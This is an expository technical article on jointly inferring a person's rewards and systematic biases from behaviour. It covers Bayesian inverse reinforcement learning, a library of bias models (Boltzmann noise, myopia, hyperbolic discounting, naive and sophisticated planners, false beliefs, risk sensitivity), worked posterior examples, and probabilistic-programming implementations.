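# Inferring rewards and human biases together from a library of candidate models

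## What is inferred, and the ideas it rests on

Joint inference of rewards and biases works out what a person wants by observing what they do, without assuming that they choose well. The system's designer writes down several candidate models of how people turn wants into actions, including some with systematic errors, and gives each model a starting probability. The system then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the person's wants and errors together. The method draws on machine learning and cognitive science, and it suits systems that act on people's preferences, such as recommenders and household robots.

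A person goes out for lunch and, most days, ends up in a donut shop. She may like donuts best, or she may prefer the vegetarian cafe further along, set out for it every time, and give in when she passes the donuts. An observer who sees only where she eats has to decide between these explanations, usually by assuming that people choose what they value most, apart from random error. Under that assumption, the observer concludes that she prefers donuts, because someone who clearly preferred the cafe would end up in the donut shop only occasionally through random error. But temptation pushes her the same way at every lunch, so if she does prefer the cafe, each further visit to the donut shop makes the observer surer of the wrong answer.

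The donut shop example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, which also describes someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about whether they value it, so good prediction is a poor check on this kind of mistake.

Assuming that people are rational, or rational apart from random noise, can do harm. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person as a mixture of a fast, automatic system and a slower, deliberate one, and shows that an algorithm that assumes this person is rational can suggest interventions that leave them worse off. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that treating them as merely noisy could give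 a worse estimate of their rewards than skipping the inference. Still, the assumption of rationality is a reasonable one to use. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* that it underpins expected utility theory, which supports algorithms that scale to large problems and predict behaviour in new situations. Until recently, nobody had an equally general account of how people depart from rationality.

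### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

A Markov decision process is the standard description of someone acting over time. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Many versions add a discount factor, a number below one that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state covers the hole, the score, the stroke number and where the ball lies. An action is a choice of club and type of shot, and the transition probabilities reflect uncertainty about where a difficult shot will end up.

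A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how much a person values it. In golf, each stroke has a reward of −1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a golfer's policy includes what she would do from a bunker even if she never lands in one.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, the reverse of planning, which derives a policy from a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for optimal behaviour in Markov decision processes. Recovering the reward function is more useful than just copying the behaviour because the reward function carries over to situations the person never faced. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe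 to be the largest published application, in which researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%. If travellers systematically misjudge some kind of road, a fit that doesn't account for the misjudgement will count it as a preference.

Economists have studied a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust show that economics and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at essentially the same formula for noisy choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. In the economists' models, the person chooses optimally and the noise reflects reasons the observer can't see, whereas in Bayesian work on inverse reinforcement learning, it usually represents the person's limited ability to pick good actions. It is impossible to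 tell from the equations which interpretation is right, so anyone who calls a choice a mistake has to assume one.

Even optimal behaviour seldom determines a single reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. In one of them, the expert's preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. A high reward in any of these three states would explain the action. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep every candidate reward function and assign each a probability.

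In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the behaviour.

To get a likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir had to assume something about how the expert chooses. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward, sticks to one policy throughout, and takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. A single number sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the probability of the evidence depends on this number as well as on the reward, but they treat it as a plain parameter for simplicity.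 Joint inference instead treats the number as unknown, along with the reward function and everything else about how the person chooses.

### The joint posterior

A bias model is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including any systematic errors the person makes. Chan and colleagues call this a planner. Noisy rationality is also a bias model, but its only error is random. Others might describe a person who looks only a few steps ahead, or one who believes a closed noodle shop is open. The library is the finite set of bias models that the inference considers. Most of them have their own parameters, such as how steeply the person discounts future rewards.

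Write R for a reward function, m for a bias model, φ for that model's parameters and D for the observed behaviour. The central formula is then

P(R, m, φ | D) ∝ P(D | R, m, φ) × P(R, m, φ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each combination of reward, bias model and parameters, we compute the policy that the bias model produces from that reward, then find the probability of each action the person took under that policy. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling gives the joint posterior, which is the probability of each combination given the observed behaviour.

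Usually only the reward is of interest. To find its probability, one adds up every combination in which it appears, summing over the bias models and integrating over their parameters:

P(R | D) = Σₘ ∫ P(R, m, φ | D) dφ

It helps to split the prior into a part for the reward, a part for the bias model and a part for the parameters. The split is a convenience, and a questionable one in places (people with a sweet tooth may also be worse at walking past donuts), but it makes the structure easy to see:

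P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Σₘ P(m) × P(D | R, m)

Here P(D | R, m) is the likelihood averaged over the parameters of model m, and P(m) is the bias prior, the probability given to each bias model before any behaviour is seen. In the donut example, a run of donut lunches is likely under noisy rationality only if the eater prefers donuts, but under a model of temptation it is fairly likely whichever place she prefers. Each bias model therefore yields its own posterior over rewards from the same lunches. The overall posterior is a weighted average of these, and it can't be computed without P(m) because the weights depend on it.

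The behaviour can partly determine the weights, since a bias model that predicts the lunches badly under every plausible reward will lose probability. But updating needs a prior, and sometimes the behaviour doesn't change it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that for one kind of fixed bias, watching actions alone leaves the odds of biased against unbiased equal to the prior odds.

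Assuming noisy rationality is also a choice of prior over biases. It assigns probability one to a single bias model and zero to all the others, which is a far more confident prior than most people would choose. Standard inverse reinforcement learning works this way, fixing the bias model and inferring the reward. Banerjee and colleagues do the reverse in their driving experiments. They take the reward as given and infer what drivers fail to attend to. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may have got into the habit of ignoring ice. Joint inference fixes neither the reward nor the bias, so its results depend much more on the prior.

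### Where the idea came from

The cognitive-science side of this work began with the question of how people infer someone's goals from a few movements. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and starts to run. They proposed that observers have a rough model of how people plan and run it backwards to infer goals from actions, much as some theories of vision treat seeing as computer graphics in reverse. They called this inverse planning. They also warned that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the evidence alone does not determine the answer, so observers need strong prior knowledge to solve it.

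Their example of the running woman shows that the amount of random error an observer infers depends on which other explanations the observer can consider. An observer who can consider only one fixed goal per person must conclude that the woman pursues her goal very noisily. If the observer also allows for changing goals or errands along the way, she may have changed her mind or just posted a letter. Baker and colleagues tested this by having sixteen people watch figures move through simple mazes and guess, partway along, where each figure was heading. The model that allowed goals to change came closest to the guesses.

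But all these explanations concern the goal. The figures in the mazes still planned approximately well and knew their surroundings. Baker and colleagues sketched a wider scheme in which beliefs could vary too, but left implementing it to later work.

Evans took up that side of the problem in a 2015 MIT doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, which starts from the observation that choices depend on a person's beliefs and plans as well as on preferences. In their paper, released as a preprint at the end of that year, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together. They described an agent by five unknowns: a utility function (called the reward function here), beliefs about the world, a type, a strength of discounting and a level of noise. The type specifies whether the agent gives extra weight to the near future and, if so,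 whether the agent anticipates this. They gave each unknown an independent uniform prior over a bounded range.

Two imaginary people walking to lunch illustrate the role of the agent's type. Alice takes the shortest route to the vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Her route is hard to explain simply, because if she had wanted donuts she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. She is "naive", meaning that she planned as if her later self would share her present priorities. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If the library contains only noisily rational agents, the only explanations for either walk are error or odd tastes. Evans and colleagues also included naive and sophisticated agents, and their inferences broadly resembled those of people who judged the same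 walks.

A companion paper extended the approach to people who procrastinate, plan greedily or plan by rough simulation. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, the paper found that assuming an optimal agent can lead to arbitrarily large errors. The same concern has since arisen for language models, which developers train partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls an accurate model of the human decision process critical to learning rewards from such judgements.

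### A running example

The lunch-route example is too complex to calculate by hand, so here is a smaller one. A person chooses between option S, which arrives immediately and is worth 4, and option L, which arrives three steps later. Two candidate reward functions differ only in the value of L, which is 10 under reward A and 2.5 under reward B. The question is whether the person values L more than S, which is true under reward A but not under reward B.

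These figures don't include any discount for the wait. If the person values L less because it comes later, that discount counts in this example as a bias, not as part of what the person wants. Whoever sets up the inference makes that choice, and it could be wrong about a particular person, since some people may care less about later things even after reflection.

The chance of choosing S is the logistic function of 0.5 times the perceived difference in value:

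P(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (perceived value of S − perceived value of L)))

When the two options look equally good, the person has a one-half chance of choosing either. The factor 0.5 controls how closely choice follows perceived value. If it were zero, the person would choose at random, and if it were very large, the person would always take the option that looked better. The bias models describe how the person perceives each option's value.

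If a person perceives both options at their full worth, the chance of choosing S under reward A, where S is worth 6 less than L, is about 0.047. Under reward B, S is worth 1.5 more than L, and the chance is about 0.679. Seeing this person choose S once therefore favours reward B over reward A by roughly fourteen to one.

Now suppose the person perceives anything three steps away at a quarter of its worth. Under reward A, L seems worth 2.5, and the chance of choosing S is again about 0.679. Under reward B, L seems worth 0.625, and the chance is about 0.844. A single choice of S now favours reward B by only about five to four.

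## The candidate models: how each turns a reward into behaviour

A rule that values rewards three steps away at a quarter of their worth describes only one kind of planning error. A library needs several such rules, each precise enough to give every action a probability. Most of the rules researchers use change part of the same equation for perfect planning.

### One equation with one part changed

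The Bellman equation gives the value of being in a state, meaning the total reward a perfect planner can expect from there on. Write V(s) for the value of state s, P(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s,a,s′) for the reward collected on the way, and γ for the discount factor. Then

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over the states that might come next. This average is the action's value, Q(s,a), and the state's value, V(s), is the highest Q(s,a) among the available actions. Since Q and V depend on each other, the planner can start by setting V to zero in every state, then recompute Q and V until they converge.

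Chan and colleagues used the equation to organise human error. Each of their biases changes one part and leaves the rest alone:

| Part of the equation | What replaces it | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Random mistakes |
| Transition probabilities P | Distorted probabilities | Illusion of control, optimism, pessimism |
| Reward r | A distorted reward f(r) | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
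| Sum of reward and future value | The larger of the present reward and a blend of present and future | Caring mainly about the most intense moment |
| Discount factor γ | A smaller γ, a cut-off after a few steps, or a hyperbolic rule | Short-sightedness, temptation |

Each bias in the scheme has a single number that controls its strength. Chan and colleagues wanted this control because they were simulating people. An experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward to check the inference.

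### Boltzmann rationality

The usual default is Boltzmann rationality, in which the person chooses with probability

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s,a))

β, often called the rationality constant, is the factor fixed at 0.5 in the running example. The model predicts that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose, and that they are not systematically biased in any particular direction.

People's choices contain noise. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, a study in which people steered a spaceship between planets to collect points, found more noise in older adults' choices than in younger adults'.

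Versions of the model differ in whether the person expects to make mistakes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a common version in which Q is the value an action would have if every later choice were perfect. In Evans and colleagues' version, the person instead averages over her later errors. This makes no difference for a single choice between S and L, but it could on a cliff path, where only a walker who expects to stumble has a reason to take the longer way round.

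Most of the other models keep this noise and add a bias to it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated biased people by distorting the value of each action and then applying the Boltzmann formula to the distorted values. They also tried leaving the bias out of the model and fitting β to the behaviour. Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were optimistic, and it often did much worse than using the correct bias model.

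In the running example, L is the better option under reward A, so no value of β can raise the probability of choosing S above one half. An observer who sees S chosen two times in three and considers only Boltzmann rationality has to conclude that the person values S more than L.

### Short-sighted planning

A myopic (short-sighted) person gives too little weight to later rewards. One way to model this is to lower the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Another is to limit how far ahead the person plans, so that rewards up to h steps away count in full and later ones are ignored. In the Bellman equation, this limit means applying the update a fixed number of times.

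These two forms can behave quite differently. Under reward A, L is worth 10. With γ at about 0.63, three steps of discounting make L seem worth 2.5, and the person chooses S with probability 0.68. A two-step planner doesn't take L into account and chooses S with probability 0.88. If L is one step closer, the person with the low discount factor finds S and L almost equal and chooses S about half the time. The two-step planner now counts L at its full 10, and her probability of choosing S drops to 0.05.

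There is good evidence that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes work on the Tower of London, a puzzle about stacking disks in as few moves as possible, in which people fall further short of the best solution the further ahead they need to look. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies of chess in which top players look between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, though one study put the figure for grandmasters at 13.8.

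### Hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter counts a reward t steps away at

1 / (1 + kt)

of its worth, where k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1, a reward loses half its worth in the first step and is down to a quarter after three. Later steps matter much less: going from ten steps away to eleven takes off only about 8%.

Because the curve is steep at first and then flattens, people's preferences change as time passes. Under reward A with k = 1, S seems worth 4 and L seems worth 2.5, so the person leans towards S. If both options are ten steps further away, S seems worth 4/11, about 0.36, and L seems worth 10/14, about 0.71. She now leans towards L, but will switch to S as the options get closer. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces this reversal. Its discount factor is constant, so ten more steps shrink both options in the same proportion.

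Economists also use a simpler, quasi-hyperbolic curve, which combines a constant discount factor with one extra discount on all delayed rewards. It predicts the same reversals, as *It will be worth it, in the end* illustrates.

The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports that hyperbolic curves consistently fit people's choices between delayed rewards very well. Still, a library's designer shouldn't assume that everyone changes their mind in this way. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) used hypothetical choices about money to test 13,629 people in 61 countries for five anomalies. One was present bias, such as preferring $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one. In the whole sample, 54% showed at least one anomaly and 33% showed several, so nearly half showed none.

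Hyperbolic discounting fits awkwardly into the Bellman equation, which calculates value one step ahead and doesn't track how far off a reward is. Chan and colleagues use a version that divides by 1 + kV(s′), so the discount depends on the size of the future value. For a single reward of size R that is t steps away, applying this repeatedly gives R / (1 + kRt), which matches the formula above only when R is 1. With k = 1, L under reward A would seem worth 10/31, or about 0.32, instead of 2.5. Because the same k has different effects in the two versions, a designer has to choose the prior over k for a particular formula.

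### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour depends on both her discount curve and how she predicts her own later choices, because her priorities will change over time. Alice, who took the route past the donut shop and went in, was naive about this change, while Beth, who took the long way round, was sophisticated. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who keeps to her initial priorities, and compare all three on one small problem.

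Suppose someone can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If she buys it, she can then either exercise, for −16, and afterwards enjoy the benefits, for 30, or go home, for 0. A reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t).

At the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which beats going home. Once she has bought the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth

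−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home looks better.

The resolute planner buys the membership and exercises, because that was the best plan at the start. The naive planner buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home. The sophisticated planner foresees that she would go home after buying it, which makes buying worth −1 to her, so she goes home without buying it. All three have the same reward function and discount curve.

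The formulas differ only in how the planner imagines her later choices. Evans and colleagues attach a delay to each choice in a plan, and the person always acts as if the delay were zero. A naive planner lets the delay keep growing along the plan, as if her later self would still judge rewards from today's standpoint. A sophisticated planner resets it to zero at each future choice, which is what will actually happen. A resolute planner keeps counting the delay from the start even when she acts, so her choice in a given state can depend on when she reaches it. Skalse and Abate prove that the three always agree when the discount factor is constant.

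Random error makes the types harder to tell apart. If the gym-goers choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5, the naive one buys a membership with probability 0.62 and the sophisticated one with probability 0.38. A purchase therefore favours the naive type over the sophisticated type by less than two to one. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of such planners can leave their rewards ambiguous.

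Real gym members often behave like the naive planner. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. People who overestimate how often they will exercise would make this mistake. But a sophisticated person might also choose the flat fee, because it makes each visit free and so easier to face. The choice of contract alone can't rule out this explanation.

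### False beliefs

People can also plan well for a world that isn't the real one. In the Bellman equation, the true transition probabilities P give way to the ones the person believes, written P̂:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model people this way, with added Boltzmann noise. They cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging how a thrown object will move. They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and found that the beliefs they inferred about the game's physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did.

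With ten states and two actions, a person's beliefs about transitions consist of 200 probabilities, any of which could be wrong, so researchers usually restrict the errors they allow. In one version, Reddy and colleagues assume that the person mixes up the controls and expects one action to have the effects that other actions really have.

Chan and colleagues model each kind of false belief with a single number. For the illusion of control, they raise each true probability to the power n and rescale. With n = 2, an action that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise fails seems to succeed 94% of the time. For optimism, they multiply each probability by the exponential of ω times the value of the outcome, then rescale, so that good outcomes seem more likely than they are.

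An optimist's beliefs therefore depend on what she wants, which violates an assumption of Reddy and colleagues' method. The method learns a person's beliefs on tasks with known rewards and then applies them to new tasks, so it assumes that the beliefs stay the same when the goal changes.

A person can also understand how the world works but be wrong about its current state, like the walker who thinks the noodle shop is open. Evans and colleagues represent her belief as a probability for each possible state. She updates it by Bayes' rule as she observes things, and averages over it when she plans. Her error disappears once she sees that the shop is shut, whereas a person can throw things for years and still be wrong about inertia. Banerjee and colleagues describe a related case, a driver who fails to attend to ice and so plans as if it weren't there.

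In the running example, suppose L always arrives but the person believes it arrives only one time in four. She then expects to get a quarter of its worth on average.

### Risk sensitivity

Someone can know the odds and still not choose the option with the best average outcome. The best-known example is loss aversion, in which losses count for more than gains of the same size. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that, on average, people weight losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains. Someone who weights losses twice as heavily would refuse an even chance of winning 10 or losing 6. The gamble gains 2 on average, but this person values it at half of 10 minus half of 12, which is −1.

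Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, use a broader family of models from finance. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and it is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one cost never exceeds another, its risk isn't higher either.
- Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk.
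- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number.
- The risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

The standard example is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a continuously varying cost Z,

CVaR(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ v]

where v is the level that the cost exceeds with probability α. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average, and the person is risk-neutral. As α shrinks, she pays attention only to the worst that could happen.

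Suppose that L in the running example is still worth 10 but actually arrives only half the time. L is worth 5 on average, and a risk-neutral person chooses S with probability 0.38. Someone who considers only the worse half of the outcomes values L at 0 and chooses S with probability 0.88.

Risk aversion and false beliefs overlap more than they seem to. Singh and colleagues rely on a theorem that every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. A risk-averse person therefore acts like someone who considers several sets of odds possible and plans for the worst of them.

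In one driving-simulator experiment, ten people followed a car that sped up, slowed down and changed lanes at random. One driver stayed about six car lengths behind. In the model that best fitted this driver, the chance that the leader would brake was anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85, while the true figure was 0.3. Nobody had told the drivers the true odds, so this one may have been cautious or wrong about the leader.

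A set of beliefs can explain some behaviour that no single false belief can. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People strongly prefer the urn with the known mix when offered $10 for drawing a red ball, and they still prefer it when offered $10 for a black ball. Someone who believed the unknown urn had fewer than 50 red balls should switch to it when the prize is for black. But someone who thinks the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60% red, and plans for the worst case, will avoid it both times.

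### The models side by side

For the original running example, the five models give these chances of choosing S:

| Bias model | L seems worth (A) | L seems worth (B) | Chance of S (A) | Chance of S (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 10 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Risk-sensitive | 10 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| False belief that L arrives one time in four | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
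| Planning two steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The risk-sensitive person matches the Boltzmann one because there is no uncertainty here and there are no possible losses. Some other models called risk-sensitive would not match. Chan and colleagues' version of loss aversion replaces a gain of r with log(1 + r), which shrinks large gains even when they are certain. It would give 0.40 under reward A and 0.54 under reward B.

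The hyperbolic discounter and the person with the false belief behave identically, since both treat L as worth a quarter of its real value. They would differ if S were delayed too, because the hyperbolic discounter would then value S less, while the false belief concerns only L. The two-step planner chooses S at the same rate under both rewards, so an observer could not learn how much she values L from any number of these choices.

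The table gives a 0.68 probability of choosing S both for someone who values S more and chooses with some noise, and for someone who values L more but discounts it heavily. An observer who sees S chosen about two times in three could be watching either.

### Putting a library together

The table uses fixed numbers, but a working library needs a range for each parameter, and the designer has to decide what counts as a separate model. Evans and colleagues treat the type of planner as discrete, and the strength of discounting and the noise as continuous. Discrete types let us estimate the probability that someone is naive, and continuous parameters measure how strong a bias is. The division can be artificial, because someone who foresees only part of the temptation ahead of her fits neither the naive type nor the sophisticated one.

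Most of these models contain noisy rationality as a special case. Setting k to zero, setting α to one, replacing the false beliefs with true ones or planning far enough ahead gives the Boltzmann model. Singh and colleagues saw the benefit of this with one nearly risk-neutral driver. The risk-sensitive model predicted his behaviour about as well as the risk-neutral one did, so including it lost little accuracy.

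But the bias prior is harder to interpret when one model contains another. Suppose a designer gives probability one half to noisy rationality and one half to hyperbolic discounting. The probability that the person is noticeably biased can be less than one half and depends on the prior over k, because a hyperbolic discounter with a small k is barely biased. With k = 0.05, the chance of choosing S under reward A is 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the Boltzmann model.

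A person can also have several biases at once. In the spaceship study, people planned to a limited depth, ignored unlikely branches of the decision tree, undervalued uncertain outcomes and chose with some noise. Evans and colleagues simulate a person with both hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. In the running example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 who also believes that L arrives one time in four would treat L as worth a sixteenth of its value. Her chance of choosing S would be 0.84 under reward A and 0.87 under reward B, so an observer could learn much less about her reward from her choices than if she had only one of the biases.

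Covering combinations of biases makes the library grow quickly. Four biases that can each be present or absent give sixteen models. The designer could instead write one large model with a parameter for every bias, but some parameters would then duplicate each other. In the running example, raising k has exactly the same effect as lowering the believed chance that L arrives.

The hardest problem for a library may be that biases change with the situation. Eluchans and colleagues had people solve puzzles on their phones by tracing a path through a set of gems. Some puzzles required planning only one gem ahead, and others up to eight. The 65 people in the analysis tended to plan just as far ahead as each puzzle required, so a fixed h estimated from easy puzzles would make them look more short-sighted than they are.

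Loss aversion can even reverse. *Losing my loss aversion* offered people gambles with different ranges of gains and losses. When the possible gains covered a wide range and the losses a narrow one, about three-quarters of participants were loss averse. When the ranges were swapped, most participants gave gains more weight than losses.

The amount of noise can also vary with the kind of feedback. In a small study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues found that participants were close to optimal when comparing two routes, but that fitting β helped when participants had to demonstrate a route using slippery controls. They therefore recommend a separate β for each kind of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* also lets β depend on the specific responses being judged.

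A designer who assumes a bias is the same in every situation may mistake a change in the bias for a change in what the person wants. But if the bias can change freely between choices, almost any behaviour is compatible with almost any reward. A workable library needs a rule for how each bias varies, for example that people plan further ahead when the problem requires it.

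## Computing the joint posterior

Once the library is specified and every parameter has a range, finding the joint posterior is mostly routine calculation. In a small problem, a computer can go through every combination of reward and bias model. In a large problem, that takes far too long, and most recent speedups work for only one bias model at a time.

### The steps in order

1. List the candidate reward functions and the parameter settings of each bias model, or draw them at random from their priors.
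2. For each combination, solve the planning problem the way that bias model would. This gives a policy.
3. Use the policy to compute the likelihood of the person's actions.
4. Within each bias model, average the likelihoods over rewards and parameters, weighting each by its prior. This gives the model's marginal likelihood.
5. Multiply each marginal likelihood by the bias prior and rescale, so that the results add up to one. These are the posterior probabilities of the bias models.
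6. Work out each bias model's own posterior over rewards, then average these posteriors using the probabilities from step 5.

Weighting each model's conclusions by its posterior probability is known as Bayesian model averaging.

### One choice, worked through

The library for the running example contains two bias models, Boltzmann rationality and hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Each has a prior probability of one half, as do rewards A and B, so the four combinations start at 0.25 each. The person chooses S once.

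| Bias model | Reward | Prior | Chance of S | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Boltzmann | B | 0.25 | 0.679 | 0.170 | 0.30 |
| Hyperbolic | A | 0.25 | 0.679 | 0.170 | 0.30 |
| Hyperbolic | B | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.211 | 0.38 |

The products add up to 0.562, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Reward A appears in two rows, so its probability is

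P(A | S) = (0.012 + 0.170) / 0.562 ≈ 0.32

After one choice of S, the probability of reward A falls from 0.50 to 0.32. It would have fallen to 0.07 for an observer who considered only Boltzmann rationality.

Going model by model gives the same answer. The marginal likelihood of the Boltzmann model is the average of 0.047 and 0.679, or 0.363. For the hyperbolic model it is 0.762. With equal priors, these rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.32 and 0.68. The Boltzmann model on its own gives reward A a probability of 0.065, and the hyperbolic model gives it 0.446. The weighted average is

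0.32 × 0.065 + 0.68 × 0.446 ≈ 0.32

(Reward A and the Boltzmann model both end up at 0.32 only because two of the chances in the table happen to be equal.)

If the person chooses again, the update has to start from all four posterior probabilities, because the reward and the bias are no longer independent. Most of reward A's probability now comes from its combination with hyperbolic discounting. After a second choice of S, the correct probability of reward A is 0.28. Keeping only the separate probabilities, 0.32 for reward A and 0.68 for hyperbolic discounting, and treating them as independent would give 0.22.

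### Writing the person as a program

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also make random choices and give some outcomes more weight than others. Software called an inference engine computes how likely each outcome is. Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a language for such programs, using two short functions that call each other.

The first function chooses an action by calling the second function for each action's expected utility and applying the Boltzmann formula. The second function discounts the immediate utility of an action according to its delay, simulates the next state, and calls the first function again to determine what the person would do there. The calls continue until the walk ends.

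Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in the delay that the second function passes back to the first, so changing that one argument switches the model from Alice to Beth.

The observer is another program built around these two. It draws the agent's reward function, beliefs and other unknowns from their priors, runs the agent, and weights each draw by the probability it gives to the observed actions. Evans and colleagues replaced each continuous quantity with a grid of values and used WebPPL to enumerate every combination, so the posterior was exact for that grid.

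This computation would be impractical without reusing results. A walk of ten steps with four directions at each step has over a million possible sequences of moves. But a 21-by-21 map has only 441 places, and there are ten possible delays, so the agent function has at most 4,410 different inputs. Dynamic programming computes the result for each input once and stores it. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) shows how to do this for any program whose random choices are discrete.

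Programs like these are easy to get subtly wrong. A simulated person who believes that a closed noodle shop is open should plan from that belief, but a programmer who mixes up two variables can make her plan from the truth instead. A newer language called memo checks for this kind of mistake. It reports an error if one simulated agent gains access to what only another could know, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*. It has words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses" in place of general-purpose commands.

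The memo language is also fast, because it turns a model into operations on whole arrays of numbers, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*). The package's public description, PyPI's *memo lang*, reports speed-ups of 3,000 times or more for some models, and says that a planner for someone who is uncertain about the state of the world takes 15 lines and runs as fast as a hand-optimised one of 200 lines. A false-belief model needs this kind of planner. Several laboratories now use memo, and *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) lists ten recent papers whose analyses rely on it.

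### A program that branches is averaging over models

The simplest way to put a library of bias models into a program is to have the program pick one at random and run its code. The Boltzmann branch might draw only a noise level, while the hyperbolic branch also draws k. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) show in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* that this is model averaging, though programmers may not think of it that way.

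Their argument splits the program into its possible paths. Each run follows exactly one path, so the posterior for the whole program is a weighted sum of the posteriors for the separate paths. The weight of a path is proportional to

Z = (prior probability of taking the path) × (average likelihood along it)

The first factor is the bias prior and the second is the marginal likelihood, so these are the same weights as in step 5. In the running example, Z is 0.5 × 0.363 = 0.182 for the Boltzmann branch and 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381 for the hyperbolic one. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.32 and 0.68 again.

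If the inference engine returns a large sample of runs, we can estimate a bias model's posterior probability as the share of runs that took its branch, without a separate calculation.

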